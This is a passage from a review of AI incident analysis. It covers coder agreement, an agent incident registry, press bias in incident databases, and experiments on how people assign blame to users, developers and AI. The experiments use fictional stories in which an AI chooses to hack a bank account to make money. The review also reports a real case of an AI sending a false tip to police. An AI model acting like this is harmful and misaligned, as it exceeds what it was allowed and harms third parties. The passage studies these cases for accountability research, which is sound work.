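Jiao and colleagues compared labels for 150 incidents and found less agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failures. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, and breaches of formal rules from breaches of social norms.

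Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their main finding about causes as provisional. They found that harm to children occurs more often alongside problems of deployment, governance and misuse than alongside model defects. The finding may well survive the disagreements between coders, because a coder who confuses improper use with malicious use still does not attribute the incident to a model defect.

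In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records involving AI agents and similar systems, and coded whether the system acted, was the target, or produced something that a person acted on. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the check was not independent. The paper does not report an agreement score, but it marks 113 records as debatable.

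They then calculated how much those disputes could change the results. The system had acted in 380 records, and 33 percent of these involved real harm. That share would fall to 27 percent if every debatable label were settled in the way that lowered it most, and rise to 42 percent if every one were settled in the way that raised it most. The share describes this collection and does not measure how often agents cause harm. Unlike an agreement score, though, the range shows how much the disputed labels could change the result.

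### Agreeing on the wrong cause

Two annotators who rely on the same mistaken report can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The AI Incident Database links 25 press reports to the Tempe crash, and 22 of them date from 2018, before the NTSB finished its investigation. The first, from Quartz, said Herzberg was at a crosswalk, but she was crossing well away from one. Another relayed anonymous claims that a software bug caused the crash. Annotators who had only the 2018 reports might all have blamed the software's object recognition, and they could not have known that the software discarded her tracking history.

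Press coverage also determines which incidents get into the database, so counts of causes drawn from it partly reflect what journalists found interesting. Hoffmann notes that the database over-represents events that attract attention or fit current debates, and probably under-represents integration harm. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police could not have appeared there for 81 days, because nobody outside Anthropic knew about it.

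A better test of a scheme would be to have annotators code crashes from early news reports, then compare their labels with the NTSB's final findings. The NTSB can also be wrong, but its investigators have access to the logs. The test would show how often labels based on press reports match the findings of an investigation, which can't be learned by comparing two readers of the same articles.

### How people divide causation among user, AI and developer

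Analysts may also agree because they share intuitions about blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied those intuitions in five online experiments with members of the public in Britain and the United States. Participants read a fictional story about a hacked bank account, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses.

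In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The AI scored 80 on average and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied the AI's autonomy.

| What the AI decided | User's score | AI's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The method: the user asked only for money | 51 | 80 |
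| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 |

Participants saw the AI as more of a cause when it chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. They considered more than whether the losses would have happened without each party. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses were about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause.

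The third experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles, and people scored higher than AIs for doing the same thing. A human who chose to hack scored 93, while an AI scored 80. A human who only asked for money scored 51, while an AI that made the same request of a person scored 27.

The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored worrying test results or never run the tests. The 159 participants rated the developer as a strong cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed the ratings of the AI.

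In the fifth experiment, with 160 participants, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's score was 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment, where the user did the same thing but the AI was undivided. Using different participants could explain part of this 26-point gap. But the gap is much larger than the 9-point difference between the first two experiments, where the same story with an undivided AI produced user scores of 42 and 51.

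These participants were not investigators, and the stories gave them facts that an investigator would have to establish. The results apply most directly to juries, such as the one that divided the fault for the Key Largo crash. Still, investigators also decide how finely to describe a system. A report on Tempe could present the software as one item or as a detector, a tracker, a path predictor and a braking rule. If investigators react as these participants did, the longer list would make the operator seem less important, even though the evidence was the same.

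The bias would not consistently favour either the machine or the human. People judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing, which fits Elish's argument that operators absorb blame, but they rated the AI as more of a cause than its user when the AI had chosen the harmful method. To check whether the description of the software affects how analysts rank causes, an investigating body could give two analysts the same findings, with the software treated as one component in one version and divided into several in the other, and compare their rankings.
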